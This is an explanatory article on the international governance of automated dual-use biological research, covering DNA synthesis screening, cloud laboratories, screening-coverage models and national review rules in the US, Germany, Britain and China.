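# International coordination of safeguards for automated dual-use research: DNA synthesis screening, cloud laboratories and incident reporting

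## How automated biological research works and who oversees it

Dual-use biological research is legitimate research whose results, materials or methods someone could also use to cause serious harm. It is automated to the extent that AI models help design it and robots carry it out. Safeguards include reviewing research proposals, testing AI models for dangerous abilities, screening DNA orders, vetting the customers of remotely operated laboratories, and reporting accidents and near misses. Different organizations run these checks, often in different countries and under different rules. International coordination is the attempt by governments, companies and international organizations to align them.

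WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) supplies much of the vocabulary. It distinguishes biosafety, which prevents accidental exposure to a pathogen or its escape, from biosecurity, which prevents theft, unauthorized access and deliberate misuse. It also distinguishes dual-use research from the narrower category of "dual-use research of concern", which someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. United States policy has mostly dealt with the narrower category.

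### The poliovirus synthesis of 2002

In July 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus without a natural sample of it. In *Chemical synthesis of poliovirus cDNA*, Cello, Paul and Wimmer (2002) described working from the virus's published genetic sequence and DNA made to order by a commercial supplier. The resulting virus paralyzed mice. The project took more than two years, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (Hofman-Bang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026). The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid for it as a proof of principle, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 2.0* dates the funding to before the attacks of September 2001.

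The reaction was mostly hostile. CRS's *Synthetic Poliovirus* (2002), a briefing by the research service of the US Congress, collected the objections. Craig Venter, a pioneer of human genome sequencing, said it was irresponsible to make a synthetic human pathogen. Others complained that the experiment had taught specialists nothing, because nearly all of them already expected the approach to work. Wimmer replied that people had talked about the possibility without taking it seriously.

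The critics had reason to say the science was not new. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to 1981. In their account, the policy debate changed because sequence data and mail-order DNA could now replace the virus itself as the starting material. Governments had built their controls around physical samples of dangerous organisms, and those controls do not cover a sequence that anyone can download.

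Most experts whom CRS consulted or quoted thought that poliovirus would make a poor weapon and that most other agents were easier to get from nature than from a DNA supplier. CRS put the cost of the DNA in 2002 at about $100,000, while *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives $300,000 for 2002 and less than $1,000 today. On either estimate, the price has dropped at least a hundredfold. Skill is also a barrier. Hofman-Bang and colleagues recall that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly failed to obtain and use dangerous pathogens in the early 1990s, despite ample money and scientifically trained members. IFP, which wants governments to make screening mandatory, knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

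Several outsiders saw the project. The funder approved it, the supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, filled the orders, and the editor of *Science* chose to publish the result and defended the choice. Shortly before publication, the supplier had reportedly written to the Defense Department to suggest some oversight of its own industry. But poliovirus was not a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins that require government authorization to hold in the United States. Twenty years later, WHO found that the American dual-use policies of 2012 and 2017 would still not have covered the experiment, because poliovirus was not on their lists either.

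### From idea to result

A project today involves more organizations. Suppose a university researcher wants an enzyme that survives a hotter industrial process. She writes a proposal, which a funder and a university committee review. She asks a general AI model to summarize earlier attempts and draft a plan, and a specialized model to propose a few hundred candidate proteins. She then sends the DNA sequences for these proteins to a provider, a company or institution that makes synthetic nucleic acids for others (DNA or RNA made to order from a written sequence, without a natural sample). The provider ships the DNA to an automated laboratory, where robots follow her instructions and measure how each enzyme performs. She feeds the data to the specialized model to start the next round. The university, the AI developer, the provider and the laboratory may be in four different countries.

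| Point in the project | Who can check | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Funder, institution's review committee | The stated aim, the organisms, the planned methods | Results that nobody expected |
| AI model | Developer, government testers | What the model can do and, where the developer hosts it, what users ask | What users do in the laboratory |
| DNA order | Provider | The sequence and the customer's stated identity | The experiment that the DNA will go into |
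| Experiment | Laboratory operator, biosafety staff | Instructions, materials, data | What the customer later does with the result |
| Publication | Editors and reviewers | The finished manuscript | Work that nobody submits |

No one listed in the table sees a whole project. The last check, by journals, is uneven and comes after the material exists. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that journals have no international standard for weighing a dual-use paper's risks against its benefits. WHO therefore advises institutions to repeat their risk assessment during the work, whenever new data or an unexpected finding calls for it.

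### Two kinds of AI model

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text on a wide range of subjects. Biologists use them much as other people do, to read and summarize papers, plan work, write code and find out why something failed. Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, it now comes close to experimental accuracy for a large share of known proteins, which saves researchers a good deal of laboratory testing.

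Other design tools generate new sequences. IFP reports that researchers used one such tool, Evo 2, to design working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Some differed enough from anything known to count as new species. Evo 2 was trained on DNA and cannot hold a conversation, although its developers call it a genome language model.

The two kinds of model raise different worries. A general model might guide people with little training through work that used to require an expert. A design tool mostly extends what trained people can do, since someone must still make and test the sequence or structure it produces. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a general model can write the commands that operate a design tool.

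### Making the DNA

A design from any model stays on the computer until someone makes the DNA. DNA providers have developed one check on the sequence ordered and another on the customer.

In sequence screening, the provider compares an ordered sequence with known sequences of concern before making it. A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA that a rule or standard links to a dangerous pathogen or toxin and that calls for further checks. Software makes the comparison and a person examines the matches. Epstein and colleagues name Blue Heron Biotech, an American company, as one of the first to do this. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested a program that kept the reference database in-house so that customers' confidential designs did not have to leave the company. Screening has produced false alarms from the beginning because harmless organisms share stretches of sequence with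 dangerous ones, and someone has to sort them out. The method also depends on prior knowledge. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the designers of screening had in mind known pathogens and a small number of central providers.

Vaccine developers and diagnostic laboratories order pathogen DNA for good reasons, so a match alone does not make an order suspicious. The provider also screens the customer, checking who they are and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) states the aim as keeping harmful material from "those without a legitimate use". Staff may look at the customer's institution, publication record and presence on sanctions lists. If they cannot clear the order after checking both sequence and customer, they treat it as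 suspicious and must decide whether to refuse it and whom to tell. IFP considers sequence screening the easy part, with free tools available, and finds that customer checks are still largely manual. Customer checks also involve more judgment, because the provider has to infer a customer's intentions from documents.

DNA synthesis screening can be measured by its coverage and its effectiveness. Coverage is the share of providers that screen both orders and customers. Effectiveness is the share that a screening provider correctly identifies among orders that need refusal or further checks. If only a handful of companies screen, but do so with excellent software, effectiveness is high and coverage is low. IFP argues that such a system does little to reduce risk.

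A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory, which spares the user the wait for a delivery. No outside provider receives the order, so only the machine's own software can check the sequence, and only the seller of the machine or its supplies can check the customer. The Harvard biologist George Church proposed licensing instruments and reagents in 2004. A 2007 policy report described by Epstein and colleagues named the owners of benchtop machines as one of three places to intervene, along with commercial providers and the users' own institutions. Automated systems can now make fragments of up to 750 bases (the chemical letters of DNA), according to Hofman-Bang and colleagues, and some experts expect this to reach 7,000. IFP could not identify anyone who works full time on securing benchtop devices.

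### Running the experiment

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose customers specify and run experiments remotely. In *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science*, Bose explains that customers log in through an online interface, and software coordinates the instruments, the stock of chemicals and the robots that do the work and process the data. Customers can run a wide range of experiments without knowing how to operate each instrument by hand. Bose's examples, from early 2024, are Emerald Cloud Lab and Strateos, which both served mainly industry. High prices and long contracts kept many academic groups from using them. Emerald also offered DNA synthesis, so one company can be both a DNA provider and a cloud laboratory.

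Biofoundries provide equipment for testing genetically engineered organisms, such as those that produce antibiotics or biofuels. In a self-driving laboratory, a machine learning model chooses the next experiment and automated equipment performs it.

It is unclear whether automation makes misuse easier or harder overall. Lack of hands-on skill has been an obstacle to misuse, and robots can supply part of that skill. But a cloud laboratory's operator can keep a complete digital record of each customer's requests, which managers of ordinary laboratories rarely have, although the record helps only if someone checks it for signs of misuse.

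### The international bodies

The Biological Weapons Convention is the main treaty in this area and is legally binding on its members. It entered into force in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2023). Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of kinds and in amounts "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the ban depends on purpose, a vaccine laboratory may hold a virus that a weapons program may not. Members also promise not to pass such material to anyone for weapons, and to take the measures needed to enforce the ban at home. Membership is nearly universal. CBW Events (2025), a site that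 follows the treaty's meetings, counted 189 states after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190.

The Biological Weapons Convention's ban covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production". In *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, Alexanian, Berman and colleagues conclude that the ban extends to synthetic DNA and that members should therefore adopt screening. The first conclusion is well supported, since the treaty's review conferences have repeatedly agreed that it covers artificially created agents. The second is more open to dispute, because the treaty requires members to prevent misuse but largely leaves the choice of means to national authorities.

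The Convention has no inspectorate to verify that members comply. A small support unit in Geneva serves its meetings, and the introductory booklet *Biological Weapons Convention* puts the annual budget at just over $2.1 million, using figures from September 2024. The UN Secretary-General can separately send experts to investigate, but only after someone alleges that biological weapons have been used. *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists 649 qualified experts on the roster. Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, complements the treaty by requiring states to keep biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors.

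The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments, institutions, funders and journals on managing dual-use research. Its 2022 framework is guidance that each country has to adapt and put into practice.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is a voluntary coalition of DNA providers. Five companies announced it in November 2009, along with a common protocol for screening sequences and customers. An earlier industry group, which relied on volunteer labor, had faded by then. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organization in Geneva, develops screening tools and standards that providers anywhere can use. National standards bodies write technical standards, including for biotechnology, through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

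National AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, including biological ones. Britain founded the first in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes generally depend on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, and do not license DNA providers or laboratories.

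## Why national rules stop at the border

In a fictional example, a research group in state A has a public grant to develop a vaccine against Rift Valley fever, a mosquito-borne disease of livestock that also infects people. The group uses an AI model on a company's servers in state B to compare designs for the vaccine's viral protein. It orders DNA for the most promising designs from a provider in state C, which ships the DNA to a cloud laboratory in state D. Robots there produce the proteins and measure how well antibodies bind to them, and the group downloads the results. Each step is ordinary, and the whole project is legitimate.

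A state can generally make rules for people, companies and equipment on its own territory, and it can attach conditions to the funding it provides. None of the four states can regulate the whole project this way.

| State | Whom it can regulate directly | What it can require | Records on its territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The research group and its institution | Review of the proposal, conditions on the grant, purchases only from approved suppliers | Proposal, risk assessment, invoices |
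| B | The AI developer | Tests of the model, limits on access, logs of use | Account details, the group's questions and the model's answers |
| C | The DNA provider | Screening of the order and the customer, an export licence | Sequences, customer file, reasons for clearing the order |
| D | The cloud laboratory | Permits for biological material, checks on customers and experiments | Instructions, materials used, results |

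The United States applies different rules as a funder of research and as the home of DNA providers. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for research, at home or overseas, that could make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. It also prohibits some collaborations with designated countries, institutions and individuals, and violators can lose access to federal funding for up to five years. For DNA providers, a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, describes the rules on select agents and a separate list of agents and genetic sequences that need an export licence. According to the notice, both lists leave out other material that someone could misuse. An AI developer or cloud laboratory abroad that takes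 no American money and buys nothing from American providers falls outside all of these rules.

The records are just as scattered, and no state holds a full set. The cloud laboratory has no copy of the proposal that reviewers in A approved, so it cannot tell whether the experiment matches it. The authorities in D can demand the laboratory's logs, but they have to ask C for the provider's file, and C's law may protect customers' confidential designs. State A is in the best position because it can require the group to keep copies of everything and hand them over on request, but it then depends on the honesty of the people it is supposed to oversee.

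### Reaching foreign suppliers through their customers

A state can influence providers abroad by restricting what its own researchers may buy. On November 5, 2026, the United States adopted a rule requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A Chinese news report, 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall as objecting that the rule applies only inside the United States. This is legally correct, but a foreign company that wants to sell to American grant-holders will have to meet the American conditions.

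There is some evidence that US funding rules can influence screening abroad. IFP spoke to a provider in Germany that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants under an earlier version of the US screening rule. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide through commercial incentives, with little need for diplomacy. A bill before the US Senate would go further than the current policy. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every provider that sells to US customers to screen orders, whoever pays for the research.

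One German company is an anecdote, however, and the approach has obvious limits. A provider that sells only to local customers, or to countries without such a rule, has no reason to comply. A small state has far less purchasing power than the United States. Even in the United States, the current policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

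### Regulatory arbitrage and free riding

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. It does not require bad intentions. If C required its providers to check every customer by hand, and this delayed orders by a week, the vaccine group might switch to a provider in a fifth state to meet a deadline. People who intend harm have a stronger reason to look for weak rules. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that they do not have to defeat a screening system if they can order from somewhere that has none.

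A free-rider problem makes this worse. A provider that screens pays for it, while everyone benefits from the lower chance of a deliberate epidemic, including competitors that do not screen. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer's check cost about $14 per customer. A typical gene-length order sells for $70 to $210, so the check would take between 7% and 20% of the price for a new customer placing a single order. AI assistance reduced the cost to $1.18 in the same study, so the burden may shrink. But a provider that skips the check risks little, because investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker without good records.

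The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would avoid £3.50 in pandemic losses for every £1 spent. Almost none of that benefit would go to the companies doing the screening.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, doubts that screening is much of a competitive handicap, because the biggest companies have volunteered to do it. This is a reasonable point about big companies, but they can spread the cost of software and trained staff over many orders, and they have reputations to protect, so their behavior is weak evidence about a small firm with thin margins. American DNA manufacturers have also asked Congress to make screening compulsory. Their leaders signed an open letter alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening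 and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is partly self-interested, since companies that already screen would gain from a law that imposed the same cost on their rivals. But we would also expect them to support such a law if free riding were a real problem for them.

Governments have a similar incentive to wait for others. A state that imposes screening bears the administrative cost and may annoy its own researchers, while much of the protection goes to other countries. Van der Kley (2026) adds in *Voluntary Weapons Control* that states have had limited interest in regulating technologies that could help someone make biological weapons, because these weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield.

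Many governments have probably never made the calculation. *Compounding asymmetries* finds that screening is missing from policy discussion in much of the world. When IBBIS interviewed people in 15 African countries, researchers said their providers did little or no screening, and few of these countries had clear rules on DNA synthesis. A provider there that screens voluntarily may find no authority ready to receive a report of a suspicious order.

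### How many providers screen

IFP estimates that there are about 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. These three governments could therefore reach most providers, but even if every provider in their jurisdictions screened, coverage would be only 69% without providers elsewhere. IFP's goal is for more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030. That requires some Chinese participation, because coverage would be 67% if every provider outside China screened and none inside it did. Two Chinese-linked companies, BGI and GenScript, already belong to the IGSC and have committed to its screening protocol.

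Estimates of how much screening happens today seem to conflict. *Compounding asymmetries* reports, from IBBIS data, that only 69 of more than 700 known providers (about 10%) have publicly identifiable screening mechanisms, while ChinaTalk says that firms with roughly 80% of global synthesis capacity screen voluntarily.

Both figures could be correct. In a market with 100 providers, for example, ten large providers might have 80% of the capacity. If only those ten screen, screening covers 80% of capacity but 10% of providers. If six of the ten describe their screening on a website, a researcher looking for public evidence will find it for 6% of providers.

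The capacity figure roughly measures how much of the world's synthetic DNA undergoes some kind of check, but it is a poor guide to how hard it would be to find a provider that does not screen, because someone looking for one can choose a company of any size. Coverage, which counts companies, is more useful for that.

The capacity figure is also old, and it comes from the industry. An undated article in the trade magazine GEN, apparently from the consortium's early days, reports that the founding members had a combined share of about 80% when there were only 40 to 50 gene-synthesis companies worldwide. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) attributes the same percentage to the IGSC and states that the true proportions of screened and unscreened DNA are unknown. The number of companies has grown about fourfold since the GEN article, so the share has probably changed.

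The IBBIS figure has different weaknesses, and it depends heavily on who counts as a provider. IBBIS launched its Global DNA Synthesis Map in December 2025, and the Pandora Report (2025), a biodefense newsletter, described it as drawing on data from over 1,000 companies in 81 countries, with information on third-party vendors as well. IFP believes there are up to five times as many manufacturers of short DNA fragments as of gene-length DNA, which may explain much of the difference between IFP's count of 200 and the larger totals. A provider can also screen without advertising it. The figure of 69 is therefore best read as a minimum for the number of providers that claim to screen, and test orders have cast doubt on some of those claims.

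### Whether partial coverage helps

Nobody in this debate thinks current coverage is adequate, but people disagree about how much protection an incomplete system provides. *Compounding asymmetries* holds that risk still depends on the least strict provider, because a person who cannot get an order filled in one place can go elsewhere. On this view, raising coverage from 20% to 80% achieves little if any provider will still fill the order. The article is a perspective piece based on public documents, and it acknowledges that no one has tested its framework empirically. It also states that deterrence grows disproportionately as more providers take part, which is hard to reconcile with the view that risk depends strictly on the least strict provider.

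IFP rejects the weakest-link view. It argues that screening can block an order, discourage people from placing one, and alert the authorities to those who do. A customer who finds a provider that does not screen will not have the order blocked, but still risks being reported while looking for one.

It helps to begin with one order. Suppose that someone places an order that ought to be refused, and picks the provider at random. If a provider that identifies the problem always declines to ship, the chance of stopping the order is coverage multiplied by effectiveness:

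- 20% coverage and 90% effectiveness: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- 80% coverage and 50% effectiveness: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- 80% coverage and 90% effectiveness: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

In this calculation, equal increases in coverage have the same effect. At 90% effectiveness, raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds nine percentage points, and so does raising it from 70% to 80%.

IFP's model is more complicated. IFP built it in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has worked on preventing biological misuse for over 25 years. It is a Markov chain, which represents a process as a series of stages with a probability of moving from each stage to the next. At the start, the person seeking the DNA may be put off or the police may intervene. Otherwise the person chooses a provider, and obtains the DNA if they identify one that does not screen, find one by chance, or choose one whose screening fails. A provider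 that catches the order may report it. A person who is neither caught nor discouraged can try again.

The last step is one reason the results are not linear. Suppose a single order is stopped with probability *s*, and a fraction *q* of the people whose order is stopped drop out, because the police find them or they give up. The rest keep trying. The chance that a person never obtains the DNA is then *sq* / (1 − *s* + *sq*). If *q* is one half (a value chosen only for illustration), the three results above fall from 0.18, 0.40 and 0.72 to about 0.10, 0.25 and 0.56. Moving from 10% to 20% coverage now adds about five percentage points, while moving from 70% to 80% adds about ten. The curve would be steeper still if rising coverage deterred more people from trying at all.

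IFP likewise found in the full model that going from 10% to 20% coverage makes little difference, and that the benefit rises rapidly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. It treats 80% as a practical target and says that nothing special happens at exactly 80%. Some risk would remain even at 90%.

The formula also shows which assumptions divide the two sides. If *q* is zero, a refusal has no consequences and people can keep trying indefinitely, so a system with even one gap has no chance of stopping them, as the weakest-link view holds. The same is true if people can always identify a provider that does not screen, because they never have to risk a refusal. IFP's optimism depends on refusals having consequences and on outsiders being unable to tell which providers screen.

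The exact numbers warrant caution for several reasons. IFP's essay does not give the probabilities used in the model, which are available on request, so a reader cannot tell how far the rise after 50% to 60% depends on them. The published results cover only gene-length DNA ordered by mail. The essay was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds projects of the kind it recommends. In a November update, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) keep the 80% target but write that screening gene-length orders is no longer sufficient on its own, because of advances in assembling genomes from short pieces. Screening would therefore also have to cover the larger and more scattered group of companies that make short DNA.

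IFP's main analogy also supports only the general claim that uncertainty can deter people, not any particular level of screening coverage. In the 1980s and 1990s, American drivers began installing LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let the police track a stolen car. Thefts fell sharply in cities that had it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried the device, because thieves could not tell which ones did. But IFP's own model finds almost no benefit from DNA screening even at 10% or 20% coverage. A likely reason is that a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a person seeking dangerous DNA may need to succeed only once.

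### Public lists of approved suppliers

If uncertainty about which suppliers screen is valuable, publishing the names of approved ones could do harm. But buyers need this information, because a group with an American grant has to know whether its provider in C is certified before it can order.

The earlier American rule, from 2024, dealt with this openly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advised customers to check the provider's website for a statement of compliance, ask the provider for one, or consult a public list that the Center maintained. One version of that list, the *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, names four American companies and one German company. The Center warned that it had not verified their statements and that the list might be incomplete.

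IFP opposes such lists because they show which providers to avoid. It prefers national mandates, under which an outsider has to assume any provider in the country may screen, even if compliance is imperfect.

The strength of this objection depends on how complete the list is. Five names out of roughly 200 providers reveal very little about the others. If nearly every company that screened applied for certification, a missing name would be much stronger evidence that a company does not screen. If the law barred uncertified companies from selling in a country, a list would reveal little about that country's market, though it might still draw attention to suppliers elsewhere. Mandates have the same drawback, since laws are public and anyone can see which countries have none. IFP replies that some providers in those countries screen voluntarily, so an outsider cannot assume that a given company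 does not. The African interviews suggest that there is little such uncertainty in some places.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The German provider improved its screening because customers cared about it. Customers can reward screening only if they know who does it, so secrecy would remove one of the few private benefits of screening. Governments would also find it harder to judge whether their neighbors' rules were working. IBBIS intended its map partly for diplomats and policymakers, who have little use for a system whose participants are unknown. IFP has seen unpublished test results that it cites as evidence of inadequate screening, but others cannot check the claim because the results were withheld, partly to preserve uncertainty.

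A regulator could instead confirm a supplier's status to registered buyers one at a time, much as the 2024 guidance allowed a customer to ask a provider directly. The vaccine group would get an answer about its provider in C without seeing a list of the others. With thousands of laboratories asking, the answers would probably still become known, but more slowly. Buyers could still favor companies that screen.

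## Reviewing dual-use research when partners are in several countries

The first safeguard is a review of the proposal before anyone orders DNA. A funder, committee or government department decides whether the work should go ahead, and on what conditions. This goes further than a biosafety review, which mostly deals with how to contain an experiment that somebody already intends to do.

Few countries have had a complete system for reviewing dual-use research. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project, run from King's College London and George Mason University, found that only one of the 27 countries with maximum-containment laboratories had comprehensive legislation on dual-use research. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, finds that most countries still lack any biosecurity framework. Countries that regulate dangerous pathogens typically use lists of controlled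 agents, export controls or anti-terrorism laws, which were not designed for judging research proposals.

### What brings a project under review

A rule can define the research it covers by the organism, the expected result, or both. The 2012 US dual-use policy used both, covering only projects that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and were likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible. Researchers could quickly check whether an agent was listed, but work on an unlisted virus was exempt whatever its expected result. The government introduced a broader policy in 2024 but soon rescinded it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*).

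An executive order of May 2025 changed US policy on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the order directed the White House science office to end federal funding for dangerous research of this type by foreign entities in "countries of concern", such as China, or in countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended federally funded work in the United States that might qualify as dangerous. The government took another fourteen months to fully replace its 2024 policy.

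The United States Government (2026) describes that replacement, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of July 20, 2026, as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Under the policy, research is "dangerous" if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatments or vaccines, changing which hosts it infects, and re-creating an extinct agent. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of hospital admissions or heavy losses of agricultural trade. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions, but after an outside review they can fund a project that only has the potential to meet them.

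### How the American review works

The review has five steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project could meet the definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution, with at least five expert members, carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying.
3. If a federal agency is considering the proposal for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
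4. A single third-party body for the whole government reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. It has 30 days for expedited cases, such as work needed in a declared emergency.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project.

The conditions can include changes to the experiments, limits on access to laboratories and materials, stronger cybersecurity, and a warning to journals before the group submits a paper. They must keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, so a scientist cannot get permission for prohibited work by offering better containment.

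The institution's committee must check the project against its plan at least once a year. Scientists must also keep reassessing their own work. If a project may have crossed into the prohibited category, they must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. These checks matter in automated research because a model may select experiments that nobody anticipated when the committee reviewed the proposal.

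The process depends on the scientist's first answer, because a project that its own leader judges harmless may go no further in it. The funding agency can overrule that judgment, and the third-party body may audit up to 25% of negative answers each year. If the body audits the full 25% and selects at random, a wrong negative answer has about a one-in-four chance of being picked in a given year.

Much of this is not yet in operation. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still included advice to watch for it. Projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had already identified as potentially dangerous remained on hold.

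NIH is also revising its separate biosafety rules, which now cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. A draft summarized by NIH (2026) would extend them to most laboratory research with biological hazards, including unmodified human pathogens. Institutions would have to follow the revised rules as a condition of funding, as with the dual-use policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law enforces laboratory oversight with penalties. Apart from the rules on select agents, federal oversight mostly does not cover private research.

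### Germany, Britain and China

Other governments divide the work differently. The EU has traditionally left the review of dual-use research to member states, though it sets common minimum rules on protecting laboratory workers and containing genetically modified microorganisms, and its research program asks applicants to flag results that someone could misuse. Germany relies heavily on scientists' self-governance. Its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, have encouraged universities to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research. The committees are advisory, but separate laws require permits for work with pathogens and for higher-risk genetic engineering.

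| Country | Main trigger | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Expected outcome and possible harm to society; location of the work | Funding agency, after institutional and third-party review | Condition of federal funding |
| Germany | A researcher's or institution's concern about serious misuse | Researcher, with advice from a local ethics committee | Mostly self-governance, alongside safety laws |
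| United Kingdom | Listed pathogens and toxins; risk class of genetic modification work | Home Office for security, safety regulator for containment, funder for the grant | Law for security and safety, funding terms for misuse |
| China | Risk class of the biotechnology research; category of pathogen | Government departments | Law |

Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to notify the Home Office before they hold listed pathogens or toxins, and lets the police demand better security. Regulations made in 2014 require official consent for the riskier classes of contained work with genetically modified organisms. Neither law requires an assessment of whether the knowledge gained would be dangerous. That assessment is left mainly to funders, several of which ask applicants to consider misuse.

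China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organizations legally established in China may carry out high- or medium-risk research, and they must get approval for the work or register it. A foreign group therefore needs a Chinese partner for such work. In 2022 the Chinese leadership also issued a science ethics policy under which an international project should pass the review required in each partner's country.

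Unlike the American policy, the British and Chinese laws bind an organization regardless of who pays for the research. The American policy is broader in one respect, because it can cover an experiment with an organism that is not on any list.

### How rules reach foreign partners

A state influences research abroad most directly through funding. The July policy bars federal money for work with designated countries, institutions and individuals, and requires agencies to judge whether other foreign institutions meet American standards of biosafety and biosecurity. A laboratory in Germany or Kenya may therefore have to satisfy both its own authorities and an American funder.

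NIH defines foreign involvement broadly. According to Harvard Medical School's summary, the definition covers any significant scientific element of a project performed outside the United States, such as the use of foreign facilities or instruments. Grant applications with such an element must have an American lead organization, and each foreign project receives a separate linked award with its own lead scientist. This should make it easier for NIH to attach conditions to the foreign part of the work.

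The July policy requires institutions that receive US federal life-science money to check all their life-science research against its definitions, whoever funds it, and to report potentially dangerous projects to their main federal funder every year. Its definition of an institution is not limited to American ones. Read literally, the policy would require a European university that accepts one federal grant to check the work of every biology group on campus. The agencies' guidance may narrow this requirement. If it does not, foreign institutions may turn down small grants.

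Governments can also control research through export licences. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam, with NIH funding, made H5N1 bird flu capable of spreading between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board first asked that the published paper leave out key details, then changed its position after seeing a revised version. The Dutch government meanwhile insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the manuscript to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence had been necessary.

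In that case the funder's government, the author's government and the journal all examined the same paper after the experiment was over. A journal can at least apply its policy to authors anywhere. But the July policy only suggests that editors consider stricter review of such manuscripts, and an author who faces objections can try another journal or post the paper online.

Governments are also restricting collaboration for economic and strategic reasons. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China’s MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) describes a proposed American rule that would bar certain investments and joint ventures with Chinese biotechnology companies. China has also proposed restrictions. Such measures depend on who the partner is and what field it works in, so they could block a harmless vaccine project but not a risky one between two friendly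 countries.

### Two rules applied to the vaccine project

The Rift Valley fever project shows how reviewers in different countries can disagree. Suppose that state A, which funds the research group, reviews projects by expected outcome, as the United States now does. State D, where the cloud laboratory is located, requires a permit for any work with a listed virus or its genes, and Rift Valley fever virus is on its list.

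| Version of the project | A's outcome rule | D's list rule |
|---|---|---|
| The original: produce one viral protein and measure how antibodies bind to it | No review | Permit needed |
| Test whether an unlisted livestock virus could adapt to a new species | Review, possible refusal | No permit needed |
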